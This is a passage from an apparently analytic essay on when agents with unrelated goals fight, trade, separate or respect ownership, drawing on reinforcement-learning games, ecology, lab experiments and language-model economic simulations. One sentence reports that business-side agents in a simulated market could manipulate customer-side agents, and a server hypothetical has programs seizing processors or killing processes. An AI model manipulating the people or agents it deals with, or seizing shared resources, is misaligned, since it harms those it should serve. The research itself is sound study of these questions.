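About 65 per cent of students behaved as the theory predicts, choosing flip at least as often in each of the longer games as in the one-round game, and more often in at least one of them. Five students never chose flip and three always did. Students chose flip only slightly more often when the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, although its expected advantage grew from 15 points to 75. The order of the matches may have mattered. In a session that started with one-round matches and moved to longer ones, the share of flip choices rose from 22 to 51 to 73 per cent. In a session that ran in the opposite order, students chose flip 57 per cent of the time at 0.75 and 59 per cent at 0.5.

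The experiment leaves out much of the distrust in the model. Once two students had agreed to split, neither could attack in a later round, but both still had to pay 30 points a round for arms. Fighting was the only way to stop paying. The results therefore show that many people will gamble on a permanent win when the gamble has a higher expected value. The experiment didn't test whether people would spend so much on arms if they could choose, or how they would behave if losers could return.

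### Races for permanent claims

Agents may also compete to be the first to own something that no one can later take away. Suppose a railway will reach a plot of land in ten years, and the land will then yield one unit a year. The first person to live there will own it permanently, but anyone who lives there before the railway arrives gives up one unit a year in wages. A settler with no rivals would wait for the railway, but if there are several settlers, each has a reason to arrive slightly before the others.

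With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a settler who arrives six years early gives up 4.7 units for land that is then worth 5.3. Arriving seven years early would bring a loss. The race therefore uses up almost nine-tenths of the land's value, even though nobody attacks anyone. The economist Yoram Barzel analysed such a race among inventors in 1968. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) examines the race for land on the American frontier.

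Making the claim less permanent shortens the race. If each claim had a 20 per cent chance of lapsing every year, it would be worth a settler's while to arrive at most two years early. In this example, the settlers waste less when ownership is less secure. Insecure ownership would be more wasteful if the owner had a stock to preserve, as with the patch of apples.

The losses are also smaller when the competitors differ. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* reports that early models of open-access resources assumed identical users and predicted that competition would use up the whole value. Later theory and observation suggested that some users keep part of it. In the railway example, a settler who gives up only half a unit a year can beat the others by arriving seven years early, and keeps 2.2 of the 4.8 units the land is then worth. Agents with unrelated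 goals will often differ in this way because they have different uses for their time and for the resource.

Two programs on a server could get into the same kind of race if the first to request a processor kept it permanently. Both would request processors before they had any work for them. If a reservation expired whenever its processor was idle, the programs would have much less reason to hurry.

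### Territory, a game with permanent losses

In the Melting Pot game Territory, captures are easy to undo. A player claims a wall by painting it in its own colour, and another player can paint over it at any time. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, the paint takes 25 steps to dry, after which the wall earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. Players can also destroy walls or remove each other.

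Attacks with the beam have permanent effects. Two hits destroy a wall, and nobody can claim it afterwards. Two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode, and all the walls it had claimed become unclaimed. The attacker doesn't automatically gain those walls and may have to race the remaining players for them.

Players are removed for less time in several other Melting Pot games. In Clean Up, for instance, a player that has been hit returns after 50 steps. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* labels 12 of its 21 games reversible and 9 irreversible, as a rough guide. Territory and Commons Harvest are both labeled irreversible, but for different reasons. In Commons Harvest, a patch of apples that players have picked bare never grows back.

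The drying time determines how much value a player destroys by painting over a rival's wall. A newly painted wall took 100 steps to start producing reward in the 2021 version and 25 steps in the later one. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, a wall that already produces reward is worth about 1 point, if we ignore the end of the episode. A newly painted wall is worth 0.37 points in the 2021 version and 0.78 in the later one, so taking over a wall destroys 63 per cent of its value in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. By the reasoning above, the shorter delay should make players more willing to take walls from each other.

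The designers intended peace to be possible. In the version called Rooms, each player starts in a separate room and can claim the walls around it. A player that wants more must break through a wall, which destroys it permanently. Agapiou and colleagues explain that one invasion could lead to others, because the invader leaves its own room undefended. That gives a neighbour a reason to invade, leaving its own room empty in turn. They also expect trouble when one player does nothing, because whoever takes over its walls may end up with more territory than it can defend.

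The designers trained opponents that behaved very differently under the same rules. To produce aggressive ones, they trained agents alongside others that earned an extra reward for firing the beam. The agents they kept earned points only from walls, but still learned to invade their neighbours and claim what those neighbours owned. Another opponent, trained for a version with five players and a random maze, claims a moderate amount of territory and mostly tolerates its neighbours. Permanent removal therefore doesn't force agents to fight. The aggressive agents seem to have learned to attack partly because they trained among attackers, which would fit an explanation based on fear, though they may also have learned that attacking earned them more reward.

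Permanence applied to all of these opponents, so comparing them can't show how much difference it makes. Comparing Territory with Gathering would not settle it either, because the two games also differ in their maps, rewards and number of players. The closest evidence comes from Gathering, where agents fired more often when a hit kept the rival away for longer. In the apple example with 1.8 apples growing per step, an attack would bring a net gain if the rival stayed away for more than 45 steps. If removal lasted until the end of a 1,000-step episode, almost any successful attack would bring a net gain, except near the end.

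A more direct test would keep Territory's map and rewards and change one rule at a time. One set of agents could learn with removals of different lengths, and another with walls that grow back after different delays. If the reasoning above is right, agents should attack each other more when removed players stay away longer, but break through walls less often when broken walls take longer to grow back.

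## Trade, separation and settled ownership: when unrelated goals stay compatible

Agents with unrelated goals can share an environment peacefully if there is enough for everyone. Even when resources are scarce, they may avoid fighting if they need different things and can trade, if they can move apart, or if they all accept a rule about who owns what.

### When needs differ

Suppose the shared server has graphics processors and general-purpose processors, and an administrator gives each program 10 hours a day on each type. The film renderer produces 3 frames per hour on a graphics processor and 1 on a general-purpose one. The protein folder predicts 3 structures per hour on a general-purpose processor and 1 on a graphics processor.

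| | Frames per day | Structures per day |
|---|---|---|
| **Each program uses its own hours** | 40 | 40 |
| **They swap 10 hours for 10 hours** | 60 | 60 |
| **The renderer takes everything** | 80 | 0 |

Both programs gain from the swap, and would gain at any other rate between 1/3 and 3 general-purpose hours per graphics hour.

Trade can weaken the incentive to seize resources without removing it. Before the swap, the renderer could gain 40 frames a day by taking the folder's hours. After the swap it could gain only 20, because the folder's remaining hours are less useful for rendering. If seizing and holding those hours used up 30 frames' worth of work a day, the renderer would do better to attack if it couldn't trade, but not if it could. The regional model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares depends on the same comparison between trade and force. If general-purpose processors were useless for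 rendering, the folder would have nothing worth taking after the swap.

A shared bottleneck can bring the conflict back even if the programs still prefer different processors. Suppose every hour of work also needs one unit of network capacity, and the server has only 20 units a day. After the swap, the two programs could use 40. If each gets 10, the renderer finishes 30 frames, but it could finish 60 by taking the folder's units. It can't trade its spare graphics hours for them, because the folder has no use for more graphics hours.

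### Learning to barter

Economic examples like this assume that both sides already know how to trade. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could learn to trade by trial and error. In their game, Fruit Market, five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers move around a map of fruit trees. An Apple Farmer harvests a ripe apple tree at once but has only a 5 per cent chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. It earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, the two fruits are swapped.

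An agent can advertise a trade of up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other, such as two apples for one banana. If another agent within four squares makes a compatible offer, the game swaps the fruit automatically.

The agents soon learned to harvest the fruit they were good at harvesting and trade it for the fruit they preferred. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on swapping three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they swapped three apples for two bananas, so an apple's price fell from 1 banana to about 0.67. Both sides would have gained at any price the game allowed, from one-third of a banana to three bananas per apple, so the rewards did not require these particular prices.

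Prices responded more to supply than to demand. Across a wider range of tree densities, the price of apples fell as they became more plentiful. But when Johanson and colleagues made apples up to five times as rewarding for Banana Farmers, neither their price nor the number harvested rose.

Different needs were not enough to start trade. Agents normally lost a point per step if they went more than 30 steps without eating, so they learned to carry spare fruit. Without this penalty, almost no trade emerged, even though it would have benefited everyone. The agents mostly harvested the fruit they liked and ate it quickly, so they rarely had spare fruit to try trading. Trade returned when each agent could harvest only one kind of fruit.

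Agents in this game couldn't attack each other or take fruit by force, and because the swap was automatic, neither side could keep its own fruit after receiving the other's. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with actions for dropping fruit or giving it away, the agents stopped using those actions almost immediately. The experiment therefore shows that agents with different tastes can learn to trade when the environment guarantees the exchange, but not that they would choose trade over theft.

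### Trade without a guarantee

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) removed the guarantee. Four agents gathered fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. Eating both at once earned 1 point per step, while eating only one kind earned 0.1. The agents all had the same tastes but often ended the day with different food. Darkness was harmful, so they spent each night around a campfire, where they could drop food and pick it up.

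After a long period without trade, the agents formed pairs that exchanged food. The partners stood a square apart, each dropped half a unit, and then they swapped places. The gap gave each agent time to take its food back if the other cheated. Garbus and Pollack took control of agents and tried to cheat their partners, but failed every time. When they instead controlled agents outside a pair, they intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs.

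In another run, an agent dropped some greens to lure a second agent away before trading with a third. When the experimenters stopped it from dropping the greens, the second agent blocked the trade by standing in the way. Garbus and Pollack compare dropping the greens to tolerated theft, in which an owner gives up some food because defending it would be more trouble than it is worth.

Two-way trade hardly developed when darkness was harmless or less harmful. Agents then had less reason to spend the night beside the same partners and could more easily gather both foods themselves. So trade without a guarantee seems to need repeated meetings and a way to withdraw from a bad exchange. These agents could obstruct but not injure or remove each other, so the experiment is still a mild test.

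In the Apple-Pear game, agents with different tastes can still be tempted to take the fruit the other prefers. The game, from *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018), has two agents on a grid with one apple and one pear. One agent earns 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the other earns the reverse. Each agent loses 0.01 points per step.

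If each agent takes its favourite, both earn 1 point, ignoring the walking. An agent that also takes the other's favourite earns 1.5 and leaves the other with nothing. If both go after both fruits and each gets half of everything, they earn 0.75 each. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trade can't improve on each agent taking its favourite, because that already gives the pair its highest combined score. Each agent is still tempted to take the other's fruit because it would gain another half-point.

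Wang and colleagues trained their agents to give some weight to each other's rewards, so the results don't show how often purely self-interested agents would take both fruits. But the payoffs show when doing so would benefit them. A fruit worth 0.5 justifies walking up to 50 extra steps, while one worth 0.05 justifies only 5. Different tastes therefore protect agents better when each has little use for what the other wants, or when they live far apart.

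### Language models with something to exchange

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether language models would start exchanging resources without being told to. Each simulated world ran for up to 25 days with six agents, all copies of the same GPT or DeepSeek model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a small amount whenever it used the model, and dropped out when its energy reached zero. The agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity tasks, and three new tasks appeared each day.

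In one world without tasks, the agents talked and voted but never transferred energy. In 12 worlds with tasks, they made 86 transfers, although two of those worlds had none. Some transfers were loans, and 34 went to agents that could not otherwise have met the next day's charge. This is weak evidence that agents need productive work before they will exchange anything, because only one world lacked tasks, but it fits the finding from Fruit Market that agents must have something to spare.

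The tasks were also a bottleneck. In some worlds, the agents elected one agent to assign tasks, and candidates sometimes promised access in exchange for votes. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang made running out of energy harmless. The agents in those worlds made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but they made 36 promises of access to tasks and contested 89 elections.

The agents had little material reason to compete for energy that no longer did anything. They may have been imitating human politics, but in other worlds, replacing the political terms with neutral symbols did not reduce the number of candidates. Ending one shortage stopped agents from helping each other with energy, but not from competing for control of the work.

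The rules of exchange also affect how much agents gain from trade. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four language-model buyers and four sellers could each trade one unit per period. Changing only the rules altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did. When agents bargained in pairs, prices were close to the competitive level, but the agents missed many trades that would have benefited both sides. Trade can also involve deception. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents acting for businesses could manipulate those acting for customers.

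### Moving apart

Agents that have nothing to trade may still avoid conflict by using different places. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) trained up to 128 agents at a time to find food and water on a large map, in an environment of the same name. An agent earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive. Water was unlimited, but a square stripped of food took 40 steps on average to recover. In versions with combat, attackers also gained food and water from their victims.

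As the number of agents grew, they explored more of the map. Suarez and colleagues also divided the agents into populations, each with its own neural network. A single population tended to follow one long route into the map, while eight populations spread out into different regions. All the agents had the same goal, so they separated to avoid competition rather than to meet different needs.

Suarez and colleagues say this separation happens in a sufficiently large and resource-rich environment. It was clearest when meeting other agents was bad for an agent, and noisier in versions where combat brought both risks and rewards. An agent that can profit from attacking its neighbours has a reason to stay near them.

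Separation can keep agents from fighting over food as long as there is enough for all of them. Suppose one region produces 12 units of food a day and another produces 4. If eight agents can move freely and share each region's food equally, six will settle in the first region and two in the second. Each agent then gets 2 units a day, so none gains by moving. If each needs 1.5 units a day to survive, the two regions can support at most ten agents. If an eleventh arrives, at least one agent must starve, leave or take another's food.

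Agents also have to be able to move apart. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a later competition in which 16 teams started around the edges of a map and a fog began to close in after 240 steps. A fog like this can crowd a map that was large enough at the start, even if no new agents arrive. On a server, a program can move to another machine only if one is free and moving its data doesn't take too long. It may also be able to avoid other programs by running at a different time, such as at night.

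Ecologists use niche separation to explain how similar species can live side by side. A niche is the set of conditions and resources a species uses, and competition can favour species whose niches differ. Several North American warblers, for instance, hunt insects in different parts of the same spruce trees, so they compete less for food than they would if they all searched the same branches.

Learning agents can specialise by activity as well as by location. On some Fruit Market maps, apples and bananas grew in different areas, and their prices varied by area. Some agents learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive, which earned them more than harvesting. These agents changed their behaviour during training, whereas natural selection usually takes many generations to separate species.

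### Owner keeps, intruder retreats

When agents can't avoid each other, a rule about ownership may still prevent a fight. Biologists study such rules with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals meet over a prize worth V. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury. If only one is willing to fight, the other retreats and gets nothing. If neither is willing, each gets half the prize on average. The table gives the row animal's expected payoff.

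| | Other fights | Other does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Do not fight** | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose the animals can't tell owners from intruders and a fraction p of them fight. Fighting and not fighting are equally good when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. In an example from *Evolutionary Game Theory*, V is 2 and C is 10, so 20 per cent of the animals fight. Two fighters then meet in 4 per cent of encounters, and each animal gets 0.8 per encounter on average.

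Now suppose that in every contest one animal is the owner and the other the intruder, and both can tell which is which. Under the rule "owner keeps, intruder retreats", the owner knows the intruder will not fight, so it should stand its ground and get V rather than V/2. The intruder knows the owner will fight, so it gets 0 by retreating and (V − C)/2 by fighting, and should retreat whenever V is less than C. If each animal is the owner half the time, it averages V/2, or 1 in the example, and neither is injured.

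Unlike the agents that held rooms of apples with their beams, this owner never has to drive an intruder out. But the rule relies on fights being harmful to those who fight. In Gathering, firing a beam takes only a little time, so an intruder could gain by ignoring the rule. Agents with unrelated goals may also value the prize differently. If it is worth 12 to the intruder and an injury still subtracts 10 from its payoff, the intruder does better by fighting, whatever the owner does, and an owner that knows this should leave.

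*Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) points out that the opposite rule, under which the owner retreats and the intruder takes over, is stable under the same condition. John Maynard Smith's example was a social spider that leaves its hiding place when another spider enters. Both rules prevent fights, but under the opposite rule an owner has little reason to let apples grow back, because it must leave when the next visitor arrives.

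The rule fails if both animals think they are the owner. If this happens in a fraction u of encounters, both fight, and the average payoff falls to

(V − uC)/2

If the resource's value V is 2 and the loss from injury C is 10, mistakes about ownership in 4 per cent of encounters reduce the average payoff to 0.8, which is what the animals would get without an ownership rule. At 20 per cent, the average payoff is zero. Even occasional confusion about ownership can therefore cancel the rule's benefit when injuries are serious.

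### How people settle on property

Real agents have to find a rule and agree on what counts as ownership. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) describes an experiment, reported in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, in which some groups learned to respect property although they could steal freely. Each of eight participants had a field that produced red and blue items and a house where items turned into cash at the end of a 90-second period. The instructions did not mention that participants could move items to or from each other's fields and houses.

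Participants who neither traded nor stole could earn 30 or 26 cents per period, depending on what their fields were good at producing. If they specialised and traded, the two members of a pair could earn 90 and 80 cents. This gave people a strong reason not to steal from their partners, since a victim might stop producing goods to trade.

Participants chatted throughout and soon called taking other people's items "stealing", though the instructions gave it no name. One person could prevent an agreement. In one group, a participant kept taking items despite repeated appeals and offers of help, and eventually gave the reason "just because".

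Wilson argues that people start with a shared sense of what is right and state a rule of property when somebody violates that sense, rather than deriving their ideas of right and wrong from the rule. The participants had grown up with property, however, so the experiment shows how people extend a familiar idea to a new situation, not that agents without the idea would invent it.

In *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade*, people arrived at a convention of mutual taking in five of six sessions. Software agents did not invent this convention, but once the researchers made it available, the agents adopted it and behaved much like the people. Agents may therefore be able to follow a rule of ownership that they could not have discovered.

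A history of unenforced property rights can also make it harder for groups to specialise and trade over long distances. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found this in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, where participants in three simulated villages tried to obtain a good available only from abroad.

A rule can also reduce confusion about who owns something. Wilson recounts that among Atlantic whalers hunting slow right whales, a whale belonged to the boat whose harpoon line was attached to it. Sperm whales dived and could drag a boat down, so American whalers instead gave a whale to the ship whose marked harpoon was in it, even without a line.

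In a laboratory version, participants caught moving circles on a screen. If two people caught the same circle, each received a quarter of its value and the remaining half was lost. In one group, somebody proposed that nobody go after a circle once another person had a line on it, and others quickly agreed.

Language models can also form conventions, though they may not enforce them as people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents formed conventions in ten of the twelve models tested. But agreeing on a convention is easier than obeying one that requires an agent to give up something it wants. In the same study, agents could pay to punish others in a game where each could contribute to a shared fund. Such punishment raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where the researchers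 could make the comparison. If language models respond the same way to punishment for trespassing, owners who punish intruders could weaken an ownership rule.

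## How much is due to the environment and how much to the agents

Punishment that raises contributions among people lowered them among some language models, so the rules of a game do not fully determine how its players behave. Separating the environment's influence from the agents' requires a measure of how much the environment sets agents' interests against each other, whoever the agents are, and researchers have tried at least three.

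### Payoffs from trained agents

One method, described in the first section, is to have trained policies play each other and put their average rewards in a two-by-two matrix. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from agents that had learned where apples were abundant and removals short, and defecting policies from agents that had learned where apples were scarce and removals long. For each combination of regrowth time and removal time, they repeatedly drew policies from both sets and matched them for an episode until the average rewards settled.

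Most versions that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Agents had a reason to fight back because two fighters took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples.

In Wolfpack, the other game in the study, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means hunting alone. Depending on the distance and the size of the bonus, the payoff matrix could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. Hunting alone is not conflict in the sense used here, because a lone wolf spends no effort keeping the other away. Two games can have the same payoff matrix even if defectors attack in one and only fail to help in the other.

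The matrix also depends on which policies the researchers trained. Suppose agents that shoot accurately produce payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 for R, S, T and P, which make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If less accurate agents waste so much time that attacking a peaceful rival yields only 2.9, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, which has no incentive from greed, even though the environment is the same.

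### Schelling diagrams

A two-by-two matrix describes only two agents, but the Schelling diagrams mentioned earlier can describe twelve if each agent has two options and its payoff depends only on how many others choose each one.

In the eight-player token game, the rules alone are enough to draw one. Suppose every player puts in either 4.5 tokens, the best amount for the group, or 8, the equilibrium amount, and j of the other seven put in 4.5. A player's gain, plotted against j, then follows one of two lines:

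with 4.5 tokens: 12.9 + 3.9j

with 8 tokens: 16 + 7j

The second line is always higher, so putting in 8 tokens is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the others do. Both lines slope upwards because everyone gains when another player holds back.

Perolat and colleagues had to estimate their diagrams from trained policies, some that tagged and some that did not. Late in training, tagging was dominant, so in equilibrium all twelve agents would tag. But the average reward was highest when five agents tagged and seven did not. Unlike in the token game, the group did not do best when everyone was peaceful, probably because some tagging kept the number of harvesters down.

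The diagram had looked different after 500 episodes. At that stage, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the rewards of all the other agents. Later in training, when there were more than five non-taggers, the same replacement helped the remaining taggers and harmed only the non-taggers. The map, the apples and the beam were the same throughout, so the change must have come from what the agents had learned.

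### The self-interest level

Another approach is to ask how much agents would have to share before they stopped working against each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. If Rᵢ is agent i's original reward, its reward after the exchange is

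s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to make them all prefer cooperation.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 by cooperating, since it gives away and receives equal amounts. By defecting it gets 4 and keeps 4s, and it receives nothing from the other agent. It therefore prefers to cooperate if

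3 > 4s

Against a defector, a cooperating agent earns nothing itself but receives a share of the other's 4, while mutual defection gives it 1. It prefers to cooperate if

4(1 − s) > 1

Both conditions give s < 0.75, so the self-interest level is 0.75. The same calculation gives slightly lower levels for the other two games from the first section.

| Game | Cooperate with a cooperator if | Cooperate with a defector if | Self-interest level |
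|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | s < 0.75 | s < 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Chicken** | s < 0.67 | Always | 0.67 |
| **Stag Hunt** | Always | s < 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Stag Hunt requires more sharing than the Prisoner's Dilemma because, under the definition, cooperation must be the better choice even against a defector. Two agents that trusted each other in a Stag Hunt would need no sharing.

The measure also needs a common unit of reward, which agents with unrelated goals may not have. If the payoffs are frames for the film renderer and structures for the protein folder, someone must decide how many frames a structure is worth. Suppose they decide on ten. The total is then 33 when both programs cooperate and 40 when only the folder defects. The game no longer meets the study's definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the total, yet both programs have the same incentives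 to attack as before.

Apples provide a common unit, so Willis and colleagues could estimate the level for three Melting Pot games. In Commons Harvest, they started with one entirely self-interested agent and gradually added more. Groups of up to four preserved the apples, but groups of five to seven exhausted them. The researchers then made the seven agents share more and more of their rewards until the group's harvest recovered. The harvest averaged 295 apples when agents kept 33 per cent of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29 per cent.

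The estimated level for Commons Harvest was therefore between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, it was between 0.25 and 0.29. The number of agents explains most of the difference between these figures and the 0.75 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With two agents, a level of 0.75 means that each weights the other's reward one-third as much as its own, while with seven agents, a level of 0.29 means that each weights every other agent's reward about two-fifths as much as its own. By that comparison, Commons Harvest is only slightly harder to resolve than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

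The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. Agents that learned in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, although each would have earned more by switching to green. Agents that trained in a gradually growing group ate more green ones. Without this comparison, the first group's failure to learn could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the environment.

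Training affects the estimates for the other games too. Willis and colleagues started from selfish groups to be confident that sharing would get agents to give up selfish habits. Agents that had trained alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher level of self-interest, though more slowly. The self-interest level depends only on the payoffs when the matrix is known, but when agents must learn to play the game, it also depends on their training, so it has some of the same weakness as an estimated matrix or Schelling diagram.

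### The same game with different learners

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. They changed the discount factor, the size of the neural network and the amount of recent experience each agent stored and learned from. The table shows how increasing each one affected defection, which means firing in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

| Increase in | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
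| **Discount factor** | More defection | More defection |
| **Network size** | More defection | Less defection |
| **Stored experience** | Less defection | Less defection |

The effect of patience in Gathering can be added to the apple inequality from the section on scarcity. If an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25, it pays when

G × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁹) > L × (1 + γ + … + γ⁴)

where G is the number of extra apples per step while the rival is away and L is the number given up per step while attacking. If one apple grows per step, G and L are both 0.5, and an attack pays when γ is above about 0.87. If 1.5 apples grow per step, G is 0.25 and L is 0.75, and γ must be above about 0.96. Patient agents thus have a reason to attack over a wider range of supplies. The result for Wolfpack is harder to explain, because one might expect a patient wolf to be more willing to wait for its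 partner and the larger reward.

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because defection is harder to learn than cooperation in Gathering and easier in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase the prey alone, but to hunt with its partner it has to take the partner into account. The larger networks were better at learning whichever behaviour required more coordination. So the result from Gathering is poor evidence that more capable agents are more aggressive in general.

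Storing more experience gave each agent more examples of how the other agent behaved. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, this helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it. In Wolfpack, it helped them learn to hunt together.

These results imply that the environment and the agents don't each account for a fixed share of the fighting. Giving agents a larger network raises or lowers defection depending on how difficult the environment makes attacking and cooperating. On the shared server, killing a process may take a single command, while agreeing on a timetable takes some skill, so more capable programs might fight less. If stopping a process required an ingenious attack because the server protected processes well, more capable programs might fight more.

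### Language models that write players for Gathering

Language models start a game with knowledge from their training, and a prompt usually tells them the rules and the goal. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs to control ten agents in Gathering instead of playing it step by step. The models saw the results and revised the programs three times.

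In one condition, the models saw only the average reward per agent. The published example from this condition gives each agent a vertical strip of the map, but also has agents shoot nearby rivals and chase wounded ones. In the other condition, the models also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The example from that condition assigns each apple to the nearest agent, and its agents never fire. The whole group's average reward was almost the same in both conditions, at 4.59 against 4.58 apples per step with Gemini and 3.53 against 3.47 with Claude.

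This peaceful program is weak evidence about self-interested agents, because all ten agents ran the same code and the prompt asked the models to maximise the average reward. An attack that moved apples from one agent to another could not raise that average, so the shooting in the first program wasted time and was not a sign of greed. In Willis and colleagues' terms, the models were writing for agents with a self-interest of one-tenth, the value at which ten agents share everything equally. Gallego also kept regrowth and removal at 25 steps, so the experiment does not test whether language models respond to scarcity as the original learners did.

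### What the prompt changes

In several other games, language models have cooperated more than they would in equilibrium, partly because of their instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids x against a rival's y pays x and receives x/(x + y) of the resource, as in a contest with a decisiveness of 1. If the resource is worth 2 to each agent, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but gains 0.9.

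Agents prompted to consider only the current round converged on the equilibrium. With a different prompt, pairs of agents came close to the best joint outcome. That prompt included the facts that the game had ten rounds and that everyone would gain if all lowered their bids by the same factor, along with instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. Because the prompt gave agents the solution, the result shows that the models could carry out a cooperative plan but does not show that they would have come up with it.

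The plan also worked only under certain conditions. In a related game where agents chose how much to produce, cooperation broke down in the last two rounds. Agents that could see only the total of everyone's choices behaved erratically, and agents that valued production very differently went back to serving their immediate interests. Agents with unrelated goals may often face both problems, since they value a resource differently and may not see how much each of the others is using.

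*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the environment, the prompt and the model separately. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, then with probability p the agents lost everything they had kept. When p is above one-half, the group does best if each agent contributes 20 units in total. When p is lower, the group does best by contributing nothing, and no equilibrium reaches the 120-unit target.

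The table gives the average total payment per agent. In the last three columns, the prompt told each agent that only its own final cash mattered to it.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
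| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was no risk, so their payments helped nobody. Replacing words such as "must" and "disaster" with neutral ones made little difference. The selfish goal stopped most of these payments, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then both paid much less when the risk was low and reached the fair share of 20 when it was high. Three of the models could usually identify which choice had the higher expected payoff, but paid about the same whichever it was. Some of this could be caution, since a very risk-averse agent might pay 20 units to remove a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

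People respond more strongly to the risk than these models do. In the original version of this experiment, human groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. A test that replaced people with these models would underestimate how much the environment matters.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted partners that always paid 0, 2 or 4. For the four models other than Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments, while the risk and its interaction with the partners explained at most 5 per cent. For an agent that always chose the best response, the risk would have explained half of the variation. These percentages hold only for the conditions tested, since the type of partner would have explained none of the variation if all the partners had behaved alike.

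### What training changes

Training can also change how a model plays under a fixed prompt. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of seven small language models: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. In one game, agents chose between taking a little and taking a lot from a common pool. When shown up to 40 earlier rounds, the base models chose to take a little in 62 to 68 per cent of decisions on average, depending on the payoffs. The fine-tuned versions did so in 27 to 33 per cent, and the versions trained further in 20 to 26 per cent.

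This does not necessarily mean that training made the models greedier. A base model may choose between two labels partly at random, and would then often appear restrained. The trained models also responded more strongly to the payoffs. As contributing to a shared fund became less profitable, cooperation fell by about 3 percentage points in the base models and 10 in the trained ones. Training may therefore increase the influence of the environment.

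Seeing more of the past also made trained models less cooperative. When Liu and colleagues extended the visible history from 2 rounds to 40, average cooperation fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 11 in the fully trained ones. The effect varied widely between models. In a Prisoner's Dilemma described in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87 per cent of the time with no history and 25 per cent with 80 rounds, while three other models almost always cooperated, however much history they saw.

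This is compatible with the result in Gathering, where more experience reduced aggression, because the two kinds of memory are used differently. The learners in Gathering used stored experience to improve their skills, including dodging. A language model reads its history while deciding what to do, and a longer history may contain more reasons to distrust the other player.

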